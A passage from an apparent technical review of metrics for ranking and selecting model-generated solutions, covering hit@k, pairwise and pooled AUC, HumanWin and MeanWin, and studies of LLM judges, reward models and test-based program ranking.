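Recall matters more to someone who wants to collect many correct solutions, for example as training data, because every correct solution below the cutoff is discarded. A cutoff of five would usually be too small. Recall should also be reported with precision, since keeping the whole pool gives a recall of 1 but includes every wrong solution.

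### Ranking programs with unreliable tests

Sun and colleagues rank programs using tests written by a language model, some of which are wrong. The simplest score is the number of tests a program passes. ACES gives more weight to tests that separate correct programs from wrong ones. A test's separation is the share of correct programs that pass it minus the share of wrong programs that pass it. A test that every program passes has a separation of zero, even if the test is right.

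ACES estimates the separation because computing it requires knowing which programs are correct. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by the remaining tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the held-out test rank above those that fail it. It then gives more weight to tests that agree with the rest and less to tests that contradict them. One version, ACES-C, calculates the weights once, while ACES-O keeps adjusting them as the ranking changes. Both can fail if most of the tests share a mistake. On the 14 problems with the most misleading tests in one benchmark, no method ranked a correct program first on more than one problem.

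In the main experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, generated about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems mentioned earlier, and MBPP is a set of 427 basic Python problems. The table gives hit@k as a percentage. CodeT is an earlier method that groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and ranks the groups.

| Method | HumanEval, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | MBPP, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
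|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random programs | 68.4 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Number of tests passed | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| CodeT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| ACES-C | 82.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 |
| ACES-O | 84.2 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 73.8 |

On HumanEval, ACES-O is almost 16 points better than a random program at k = 1 but only 3.4 points better than five random programs at k = 5. On MBPP, every ranking in the table does worse at k = 5 than a random selection, probably because programs with similar scores tend to behave alike. If CodeT's first group is wrong, the programs in the next four places usually make the same mistake, whereas five random programs are more varied. The effect persists with a newer generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. With its programs, ACES-O reached 93.3% on HumanEval at all three values of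 k, while five random programs reached 94.5%.

Recall@5 counts five near-identical correct programs as five successes, so it would not reveal this weakness. A shortlist for an expert should contain solutions that really differ. Di and colleagues merge equivalent final answers before filling the k places.

Best-of-Majority discards answers that appear rarely among the samples and then keeps the k answers with the highest reward. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 500 samples per problem, its Hit@1 was 86.8% with a frequency threshold of 0.5%, compared with 83.6% for plain best-of-n. At k = 5, the figures were 89.8% and 89.2%, so a comparison at k = 5 alone would have missed most of the difference between the methods when the user sees only one answer. A longer shortlist does not fully protect against a scorer's errors. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a high-school contest,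 best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of samples grew from 100 to 2,000, whether it kept one, three or five answers.

### A guarantee for the top k

Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on hit@k for pools with at least one correct program. If the top k contain no correct program, then at least k wrong programs score as high as the best correct one. Let w be the number of wrong programs, and let p be the probability that a given wrong program scores at least as high as a given correct one. The expected number of wrong programs that match or beat the best correct one is at most wp. Markov's inequality then says that the probability of k or more such programs is at most wp/k, and so

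hit@k ≥ 1 − wp/k.

With 100 wrong programs and p = 0.01, this bound guarantees a hit@5 of at least 80% but gives no guarantee at k = 1. A scorer can order 99% of pairs correctly and still put a wrong program first, because a large pool contains many wrong programs and only one of them has to outscore the correct ones.

The second half of the proof shows that p is at most exp(−md²/2) for m equally weighted tests whose average separation is d > 0. Adding tests lowers this bound, and improving their separation lowers it more because d is squared. For 500 tests with an average separation of 0.2, p is below 0.00005, which guarantees a hit@1 of more than 99% even against 100 wrong programs. This is probably too optimistic, since the proof assumes that the test outcomes are independent. Tests written by the same model may share a misunderstanding of the problem, in which case 500 of them provide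 much less evidence than 500 independent tests.

### Ranking programs by a model's internal state

Ribeiro and colleagues rank programs without running tests. They show a language model a task with a correct program, then the same task with a wrong one, and record the model's internal activations at the end of each prompt. They extract a direction associated with correctness from the differences between these activations over several tasks. A new program's score is the position of the model's activations for it along that direction. One version uses just five synthetic tasks for fitting, which takes about a second.

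The study tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model generated ten programs per task and ranked them itself. On 121 HumanEval tasks, with a direction fitted on other HumanEval tasks, Mistral's hit@k rose from 41.3% at k = 1 to 64.5% at k = 5, close to its pass@10 of 67.8%. Qwen's rose from 85.1% to 95.0%, and its pass@10 was 95.9%.

Much of this 23-point rise from k = 1 to k = 5 comes from the length of the shortlist. Five programs picked at random from ten have a 50% chance of including a correct one if only one is correct, and a 92% chance if three are. A single random pick from Mistral's programs was correct on 38.0% of tasks, and pass@10 was 67.8%. These figures imply that five random picks would include a correct program on at least about 51% of tasks, so the ranking adds at most about 13 points at k = 5.

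The 367 BigCodeBench tasks are much harder, because the researchers kept only tasks that three larger models had all failed. These are the results, in per cent, for the direction fitted on synthetic tasks:

| Model | Random pick | Ranked, k = 1 | Ranked, k = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral | 3.5 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 16.6 |
| CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| OpenCoder | 7.6 | 8.4 | 21.0 |

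Qwen reaches 10.6% at k = 2, so the second program accounts for nearly half of its rise from k = 1 to k = 5. The study compares OpenCoder's 21.0% at k = 5 with the 11.4% that the model achieves in one attempt, but a like-for-like comparison would use k = 1, where the ranking achieves a lower 8.4%. The ten ranked programs were sampled with more randomness, which makes the pool more varied but seems to make each program less likely to be correct. The shortlist would help a developer willing to check five programs, but one who wants a single program would have done better without the ranking.

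The method is also sensitive to the examples used to fit it. On HumanEval, OpenCoder's hit@1 was 80.2% when the method was fitted on synthetic tasks and 63.6% when it was fitted on HumanEval tasks, compared with 76.9% for a random pick. Qwen's hit@1 fell to 28.1% when the method was fitted on a set of beginner-level problems, compared with 64.5% for a random pick. Ribeiro and colleagues report that only a few of their comparisons between rankings were statistically significant.

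## How well are correct and wrong solutions told apart, pair by pair?

Unlike top-1 accuracy and Recall@5, pairwise AUC uses the whole ranking. If C is again the set of correct candidates and W the set of wrong ones,

AUC = (wins + ½ · ties) / (|C| · |W|),

where a win is a pair in which the correct candidate scores higher. Half credit is what breaking a tie at random would earn on average.

The artificial pool has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Under scorer A, every correct solution scores above W2, W3, W4 and W5 but below W1, so each wins four comparisons and the AUC is 20/25, or 0.8. Under scorer B, C1 wins all five of its comparisons and the other correct solutions win none, so the AUC is 5/25, or 0.2. Scorer C has 10 wins, 12 ties and 3 losses, which gives an AUC of 0.64.

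On average, (1 − AUC) · |W| wrong candidates score above a correct one, counting a tie as half a candidate. That is one wrong candidate for scorer A and four for scorer B.

### The area under a curve

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. This curve comes from a different task, in which a system accepts every candidate whose score reaches a threshold and rejects the rest. The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates accepted. Lowering the threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest raises both rates from 0 to 1, and the ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

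For scorer A, the system accepts W1 first, so the curve moves right to a false positive rate of 0.2 while the true positive rate stays at 0. The system then accepts the five correct solutions, and the curve rises straight to a true positive rate of 1. It stays at that height as the system accepts the remaining wrong solutions, so the area under the curve is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. For scorer B, the system accepts C1 first, and the curve rises to 0.2. It stays at that height while the system accepts all five wrong solutions, then rises to 1 as the system accepts the remaining correct ones, so the area is 0.2.

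These areas equal the pair counts because each wrong candidate adds a strip to the area under the curve. The strip is 1/|W| wide, and its height is the share of correct candidates that the system has already accepted, which are the ones that score higher. Its area is therefore the number of pairs that the wrong candidate loses, divided by |C| · |W|, and the strips add up to the AUC. If a correct and a wrong candidate tie, the system accepts them together and the curve moves diagonally. The triangle under the diagonal has half the area of the full rectangle, so the tied pair gets half credit.

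Statisticians know the same count as the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which they use to test whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. U is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, so AUC is U divided by the number of pairs. There is a shortcut that avoids listing the pairs. Rank all candidates from 1 for the lowest score upwards, let tied candidates share their average rank, and add up the ranks of the correct ones. If this sum is R, then

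U = R − |C| · (|C| + 1) / 2.

The subtracted term is the smallest rank sum that |C| candidates can have. Scorer A uses each grade from 1 to 10 once, so its grades are also the ranks. The correct solutions have a rank sum of 5 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 35, and subtracting the minimum of 15 leaves 20.

### Chance level and reversed scores

A scorer that gives every candidate the same score ties every pair, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. A scorer that assigns random scores wins each pair with probability one half, so its AUC averages 0.5. Neither result depends on how many candidates are correct. This makes AUC easier to compare across datasets than top-1 accuracy, whose chance level is the share of correct candidates.

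The smaller GPT-OSS judge had a lower top-1 accuracy on graduate-level problems than on contest problems. This was probably not only because the graduate-level pools contained fewer correct solutions, since its AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of correct solutions, fell too. Son and colleagues found that it fell from 69.1% on the contest problems to 51.3% and 48.8% on the two graduate-level sets, which is about what random scores would give. The labels on those sets came from agreement between language models, and random labelling errors pull any AUC towards 50%. But CBU reached 62.0% and 69.8% with the same labels, so labelling errors can't fully explain the judge's result.

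On ExpertMath, where experts checked the labels, CBU had a higher AUC than the LLM judge for all four models. The figures are in per cent:

| Model | LLM judge | CBU |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0 | 79.2 |

With five wrong solutions in the pool, an AUC of 71.4% means that an average of 1.4 of them score above a correct solution. At 79.6%, the average is 1.0.

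An AUC well below 0.5 can't come from a lack of information if it is an average over many problems. Noise pulls the average towards 0.5, so a much lower value means that the scorer tends to put wrong solutions above correct ones. A single pool is different. When scores are random and have no ties, the standard deviation of the AUC on one pool is

√((|C| + |W| + 1) / (12 · |C| · |W|)),

which is 0.19 for five correct and five wrong candidates. Of the 252 possible arrangements of such a pool, 19 have an AUC of 0.2 or less, so scorer B's result on one problem could be bad luck. Averaged over 70 problems, the standard deviation falls to 0.023, and an AUC of 0.2 would be 13 standard deviations below chance. The AceMath reward model, with an AUC of 20.75% on ExpertMath, is close to that position.

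Reversing all scores turns an AUC of x into 1 − x, so a scorer with an AUC of 0.2 contains as much information about the order as one with 0.8. To use that information, we need labelled problems that reveal the reversal, and whatever caused it must also be present on new problems. If a scorer marks down long solutions and the correct ones in the test happened to be long, reversing its scores could make its rankings worse on other problems.

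### Rescaling, errors at the top, and pools with one label

Strictly increasing rescaling of the scores changes neither a pool's AUC nor the choice of its top candidate. One can therefore use AUC to compare a judge that grades from 1 to 10 with CBU, whose scores are fractions. Rounding is not strictly increasing, because it can turn two different scores into a tie.

Changing the grading scale in the judge's prompt may change how the model grades as well as the range of its scores, but the effect on the order of the candidates can be small. Son and colleagues had the two GPT-OSS judges grade the candidates again with two other prompts, one that used a scale from 0 to 7 and one that asked only whether the solution was correct. They averaged 64 runs for each candidate. The rank correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

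AUC gives an error at the top of the ranking the same weight as an error at the bottom. Scorer A loses five pairs because it ranks a wrong solution first. Suppose another scorer ranks four correct solutions first, then all five wrong ones, and the fifth correct solution last. It also loses five pairs and has an AUC of 0.8, but best-of-n would succeed with this scorer and fail with scorer A.

Partial AUC puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking by counting only the area where the false positive rate is low. With a cutoff of 0.2, that area in the artificial pool is a single strip, for the highest-scored wrong solution. The curve's height there is 0 for scorer A, 0.2 for scorer B and 0.8 for the scorer that ranks one correct solution last. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and when two ROC curves cross, a small change in it can reverse the order of the two scorers.

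A pool whose candidates are all correct or all wrong has no correct-wrong pairs. The formula becomes 0/0 and the AUC is undefined, so evaluations have to leave such pools out. How many problems remain depends on the number of samples. A problem with base accuracy π gives a mixed pool of n independent samples with probability

1 − πⁿ − (1 − π)ⁿ.

Pairwise AUC can be computed for a problem only when its pool contains both correct and wrong solutions. If each sample has a probability π = 0.05 of being correct, this happens 40% of the time with ten samples and 99% with a hundred. An average AUC from small pools therefore comes mostly from moderately difficult problems, and it may not hold for hard ones, where correct solutions are rare and selecting one matters most.

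### Per-problem and pooled AUC

All the AUCs above come from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Many studies instead pool the candidates for all problems and compute a single AUC. This pooled AUC can be high even if the scorer is useless for selection.

Suppose a scorer rates five candidates for each of two problems. On the easy problem, four candidates are correct and one is wrong, and all five get a 9. On the hard problem, one candidate is correct and four are wrong, and all five get a 3. Every pair within a problem is a tie, so the per-problem AUC is 0.5 on both.

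The pooled set has five correct and five wrong candidates, which make 25 pairs. The four correct solutions to the easy problem beat the four wrong solutions to the hard one, for 16 wins. The correct solution to the hard problem loses to the wrong solution to the easy one. The other 8 pairs are ties within each problem and count as half a win each, adding 4. The pooled AUC is 20/25, or 0.8, the same as scorer A's. This scorer gives higher scores to solutions to the easier problem, but it doesn't distinguish correct from wrong solutions to the same problem.

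Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUC into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ · within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) · between-problem AUC,

where λ is the share of pairs whose two candidates belong to the same problem. In the example, λ is 8/25. The within-problem AUC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUC is 16/17, and the weighted sum is again 0.8.

The weight λ is usually tiny. If M problems all have the same numbers of correct and wrong candidates, λ is 1/M. With 1,000 such problems, 99.9% of the pairs contain solutions to different problems, which best-of-n never compares. In a dataset with one solution per problem, λ is 0, so the pooled AUC provides no direct evidence about selection.

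Problem difficulty raises the pooled AUC only if the share of correct candidates varies between problems. ExpertMath has the same mix of correct and wrong solutions in every pool, so a score that depends only on the problem would have a pooled AUC of exactly 0.5 there. If one problem gets a higher score than another, its correct solutions outrank the other's wrong ones in as many pairs as its wrong solutions outrank the other's correct ones.

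Pooling solutions across problems can make a good scorer look worse. Suppose two problems have the same mix of correct and wrong solutions. On one, the correct solutions score 9 and the wrong ones 8, and on the other the scores are 4 and 3. Within each problem, the scorer ranks every correct solution above every wrong one. In the pooled set, though, correct solutions that score 4 rank below wrong ones that score 8, and the AUC drops to 0.75. Per-problem AUC would stay at 1 even if the scorer used a different scale for every problem.

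Son and colleagues average the per-problem AUCs with equal weight on each problem. Weighting each problem by its number of correct-wrong pairs would instead favour large and balanced pools, since a pool of ten candidates has 25 pairs if five are correct and 9 if only one is. If the AUC is 0.6 on the balanced pool and 1 on the other, the equal-weight average is 0.8 and the pair-weighted average is 0.71. On ExpertMath the two averages agree because every pool has the same number of pairs.

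### How much of a pooled AUC comes from difficulty

The effect in the two-problem example also occurs in real datasets. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 mathematics problems. Each solution's score was the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. This score ignores the solution's content, yet its pooled AUC was 0.873.

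Earlier papers report AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for probes, which are small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activations. Bulut reconstructed one of these probes for a smaller model, using the activations after the first four tokens, or pieces of text, of a solution. Its pooled AUC on 128 problems was 0.849. Bulut then tested it within each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and wrong solutions, using 256 solutions per problem. The average AUC was 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Weighting the problems by their number of pairs gave 0.515, also indistinguishable from chance. The probe had learned to recognise easy problems, which is unsurprising so early in a solution.

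If each solution is scored by the fraction of the other solutions to the same problem that are correct, every wrong solution outscores every correct one. For example, if three of five solutions are correct, a correct one has two correct solutions among the other four and scores 0.5, while a wrong one has three and scores 0.75. The within-problem AUC is therefore always 0, an artefact of leaving out the solution's own label. Reversing the score would not give a usable scorer, because computing it would still require the labels.

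Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues found a similar gap in AI agents that carry out software tasks in many steps, as they report in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). Several published systems try to predict from an unfinished run whether it will fail, with AUCs often between 0.85 and 0.94. The researchers collected repeated runs of the same agent on the same task and compared predictors in both ways. These are the results for a set of about 80,000 runs:

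| Information used | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Model's failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The 20-turn figures cover only the runs that lasted that long. Knowing how often a model fails at a task gives by far the best pooled AUC, but it doesn't help distinguish the model's successful runs on that task from its failed ones. The within-task figures use only combinations of model and task that had both kinds of run, which were 22% of the total.

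A high pooled AUC is still useful for deciding where to use computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget and found that choosing which tasks to attempt solved more of them than only stopping unpromising runs early. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early predictors they tested were between 0.50 and 0.55. Those thresholds apply to stopping a run, where a mistake throws away a success, not to best-of-n.

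A common scorer for best-of-n is the model's own certainty, calculated from the probabilities it assigned while writing. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of certainty on five models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. The best measure had an average within-question AUC of 0.615. When two questions were compared, the one with the higher accuracy also had the higher mean certainty 74.0% of the time. Certainty is therefore better at identifying questions the model can answer than at selecting an answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUC was only 0.529, so choosing its most certain solution would improve little on a random pick.

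Zhou and colleagues then used certainty near the beginning of a response to decide how many responses to sample for a question, and certainty near the end to decide how much weight each response had in a vote. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 82.4% fewer tokens.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, in best-of-n selection on a test set that differed from the development data, the AUC over all candidates masked weak separation between correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. Going from 8 to 16 candidates raised pass@n much more than it raised the accuracy of the selected answers.

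### A judge tested on 5,000 prompts

Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* is the most detailed study of how pooled agreement relates to selection. Its 5,000 prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. Each prompt has four ordinary responses from Llama models and a deliberately bad one, which the main analysis leaves out. GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100.

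The reference labels that came with the dataset are graded scores between 0 and 1. Since this leaves no correct-wrong pairs for computing AUC, the study mainly uses correlation to measure how well the judge's scores agree with the labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together exactly along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Across all responses, the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels was 0.47. To measure agreement within prompts, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and labels, and the correlation fell to 0.27. The lower figure fits the judge's weak selection, which recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. The closest figure to a pairwise AUC is the share of pairs the judge ordered correctly, which was 55.2% with half credit for ties. Ties were a large part of the problem, since the judge used only about 20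 different grades and gave both responses the same one in 66.5% of pairs.

The variance of the scores and labels explains the gap between the two correlations. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Only 26% and 19% come from differences between responses to the same prompt. These shares determine how much within-prompt agreement contributes to the pooled correlation:

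0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06.

The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have better responses overall. A judge that ranked the responses to each prompt at random could still have a pooled correlation of about 0.41.

In an idealised case, the within-prompt correlation is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that comes from choosing the highest-scoring response. If scores and labels within a prompt both follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation ρ, a response with score S has an expected label of ρS. Choosing the highest score therefore gives an expected label of ρ times the expected highest score. Perfect selection gives the expected highest label, which equals the expected highest score because scores and labels have the same distribution. A random pick gives 0 on average, so the share is ρ for any number of responses.

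The formula predicts 27% for the GPT-5 judge, but the actual figure is 21.0%, and the study attributes part of the shortfall to ties. The prediction is only a rough guide for real data. On 300 prompts from another benchmark, RewardBench2, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%.

The gap between pooled and within-prompt agreement is smaller when solutions are labelled simply as correct or wrong. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, the pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30. Differences between problems made up 30% of the variance in those labels, so they had less room to inflate the pooled correlation. Recovery was still only 30%.

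A pilot with four samples from a single model, the usual best-of-n setup, had a much larger gap. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation 0.29 and recovery 2.2%. But it covered only 24 prompts, and another language model provided the reference labels.

### Easy candidates and other judges

Measuring agreement within prompts does not remove every source of inflation. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each set, the judge suddenly looked much better:

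| Measure | Four ordinary responses | With the bad response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Right order, ties left out | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge was no better at telling ordinary responses apart, but it had many easy comparisons to make. In pairs with a bad response, it got the order right 98.2% of the time when it chose one over the other.

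Pairwise AUC reacts in the same way, even when computed per problem. Adding five nonsensical solutions with a score of 0 to the artificial pool gives scorer A 25 more wins and raises its AUC from 20/25 to 45/50, or 0.9, but W1 is still first and best-of-n still fails. An AUC is therefore informative about real use only if the wrong candidates in the test are about as convincing as those the generator produces.

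Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. The within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. In this small sample, the pooled correlation was therefore useful for comparing judges, though it was a poor guide to how well each one selects. Even the comparison may fail in other samples, because the study proves that two judges with the same pooled correlation can have any two levels of recovery.

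Pooled correlation can also improve without improving selection. Landesberg recalibrated the five judges' scores with functions that never reverse the order of two scores. The pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

### Asking the judge to compare two responses

Showing a judge both responses and asking which is better might recover any information that ties hide. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. These are best-of-2 choices, so the results aren't directly comparable with the best-of-4 figures above.

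| Measure | Separate grades | Direct comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right order, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right order, half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from 3,662 pairs in which the judge had given both responses the same grade although their labels differed. When the judge compared these responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of the pairs, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Direct comparison evidently detected differences that the grades did not reflect. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad response, so both methods score higher than they would on ordinary responses alone.

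The advantage of pairwise comparison did not carry over to a strict best-of-4 test. Four responses form six pairs, so comparing every pair takes six judge calls instead of four, and each call is longer because it contains two responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% with separate grades and 12.3% with all six comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. When the comparisons were limited to as many tokens as separate grading used, recovery was 14.5%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8% with separate grades, 68.6% with all six comparisons and 73.2% with comparisons under the token limit.

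These samples are small, and the 40 prompts are very unlikely to be typical, since GPT-5 scored 79.8% on them with separate grades but only 21.0% on the full set. An exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts suggests the opposite, with recovery rising from 20.7% to 51.3% when responses were ranked by their wins in direct comparisons, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. The best-of-2 result shows that direct comparison can break ties well, but it is still unclear whether it improves best-of-4 selection, and at what cost.

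## Does the scorer rate a human expert's solution above the wrong ones?

Pairwise AUC treats the human-written solution as one correct candidate among several, so a scorer can underrate it on every problem and still get a high AUC. HumanWin leaves out the other correct candidates and compares the human-written solution's score with the mean score of the wrong ones, and a tie counts as half a win.

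MeanWin uses the mean score of all correct candidates instead, including the human-written solution H. These are the results for the artificial pool:

| Scorer | Score of H | Mean of correct | Mean of wrong | HumanWin | MeanWin | Wrong candidates that H beats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| C | 6 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 5 |

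Scorer A gets 1 on both metrics, although it ranks W1 first and best-of-n fails. Scorer C gets 0 on HumanWin and 1 on MeanWin. It gives H a 6 and each of the four correct model-written solutions a 10, so the mean of the correct solutions is 9.2. H is only one of the five solutions in that mean, so MeanWin is a weak measure of how a scorer rates human-written solutions.

### One score against an average

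HumanWin compares H's score with the mean score of the wrong candidates, so a single outlier can decide the result. Suppose H scores 5.5 and the five wrong candidates score 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1. Their mean is 5, so HumanWin is 1, although H outscores only one of them. If the wrong candidates score 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10 instead, their mean is 6 and HumanWin is 0, although H outscores four of them.

The pairwise alternative is the share of wrong candidates that score below H, counting each tie as half. It is 0.2 in the first pool and 0.8 in the second. Averaging the same share, computed for every correct candidate, gives the pool's AUC, so H's share is its contribution to that average.

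HumanWin and MeanWin, unlike this share, depend on the distances between scores. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes neither metric, but squaring the scores can. Squaring scorer A's grades turns H's 5 into 25 and W1's 10 into 100, which raises the mean of the wrong candidates from 4 to 26. HumanWin drops from 1 to 0, while the AUC stays at 0.8.

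The scale affects the chance level too. With random scores, the pairwise share averages 50%, like AUC, but HumanWin has no fixed chance level. For example, a judge might ignore the content and give each solution a 10 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2. H then gets a 10 in 80% of pools, and in those pools it wins unless all five wrong solutions also get a 10, which is a tie. The expected HumanWin is 67%. With the two probabilities swapped, it is 33%. MeanWin averages 50% in both cases if the pool has five correct and five wrong candidates, because it compares one average of five scores with another.

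### What the human solution adds to the test

The human-written solution is known to be correct, and its style differs from the generator's. A scorer may rank model-written solutions well using features that separate good model output from bad. HumanWin tests whether the scorer still rates a correct solution without those features above the wrong ones.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human and model styles by having three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* again, without access to the original proofs. They measured the overlap between two proofs of a proposition as the number of results both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between runs of the same model and about 0.37 between a model's proofs and Euclid's. The models relied more on the foundations,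 with about 40% of their citations going to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. The models' proofs were also longer, with averages between 375 and 702 words, compared with 314 for Euclid's in English translation. Euclid is a single author and an unusual one, so these figures may not apply to modern research mathematics.

### The ExpertMath results

On ExpertMath, the LLM judges have much more trouble with the human-written solutions than with correct solutions in general. The figures are percentages of problems:

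| Model | HumanWin, judge | HumanWin, CBU | MeanWin, judge | MeanWin, CBU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.57 | 82.86 | 81.43 | 90.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.86 | 74.29 | 82.86 | 75.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.14 | 81.43 | 85.71 | 90.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.14 | 85.71 | 75.71 | 90.00 |

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the correct solutions had a higher mean score than the wrong ones on 57 of the 70 problems, but the expert's solution scored above the mean of the wrong ones on only 34. When CBU used the same model, the counts were 63 and 58. With GPT-OSS-20B, however, CBU's MeanWin is 7 points below the judge's.

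The generative reward model built on Qwen3-235B has the widest gap between the two metrics, with a HumanWin of 27.05% and a MeanWin of 77.05%. These correspond to 16.5 and 47 out of 61 problems, whereas the judges' figures fit a total of 70, so the rows may not cover exactly the same problems. The AceMath reward model has a HumanWin of 0.00% and a MeanWin of only 12.86%, consistent with its general tendency to score wrong solutions above correct ones.

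Son and colleagues also measured how often each type of solution scores above the mean of its own pool. With GPT-OSS-120B, the human-written solution did so 44% of the time under the judge and 57% under CBU. With Qwen3-30B, the figures were 46% and 57%. The Qwen3-30B judge scored wrong solutions above the mean more often than human-written ones, at 53%. CBU scored only 8% to 14% of wrong solutions above the mean, depending on the model. Correct model-written solutions scored above the mean more often under the judges than under CBU. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 90% and 52%.

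The Qwen3-235B judge's grades cluster near 10, which affects these shares. A few very low grades pull the mean down, so the judge put 90% of the four correct model-written solutions and 53% of the five wrong ones above it, or more than six of the nine. CBU on the same model put fewer than three of the nine above the mean, so its scores cluster lower. As in the example with random grades, HumanWin rises when scores cluster near the top and falls when they cluster near the bottom. This judge's 67.14%, the best result of the four judges, is therefore probably inflated, and CBU's lead over it is probably larger than the table shows.

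### Is style the reason?

Son and colleagues argue that the LLM judges have a low HumanWin because they give too much weight to length and conventional formatting, while the experts' solutions are often terse and rely on intuition. They also argue that CBU is less sensitive to presentation.

Judges do have stylistic preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as evaluators or reward models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared markdown responses, which used headings and lists, to plain-prose versions. Four of five judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. That comparison used only 30 pairs and two readers, one of them the study's first author.

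But the ExpertMath judges also had instructions that would lower the grade of a terse solution. They had to identify gaps and missing arguments, and to treat partial or high-level arguments as insufficient unless explicitly justified. One of the published expert solutions reduces its problem to a calculation in algebra, calls it standard, and stops without giving the number. A judge that follows its instructions should mark this down even if style has no effect on its grades. The two alternative prompts, which produced nearly the same rankings, also penalise missing steps or detail, so the agreement between prompts doesn't rule out this explanation.

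Some evidence suggests that the judges don't apply the rule evenly. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that the GPT-OSS-120B judge had scored above the pool mean and CBU had scored below it. GPT-5 Pro suggested labels for the errors, and a doctoral student in mathematics confirmed them. Eighty of the solutions omitted steps needed to check the argument, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions. The judge had given these model-written solutions above-average scores despite the gaps. However, the researchers chose the 112 cases because of those high scores, so the sample doesn't show how often the judge penalises gaps overall.

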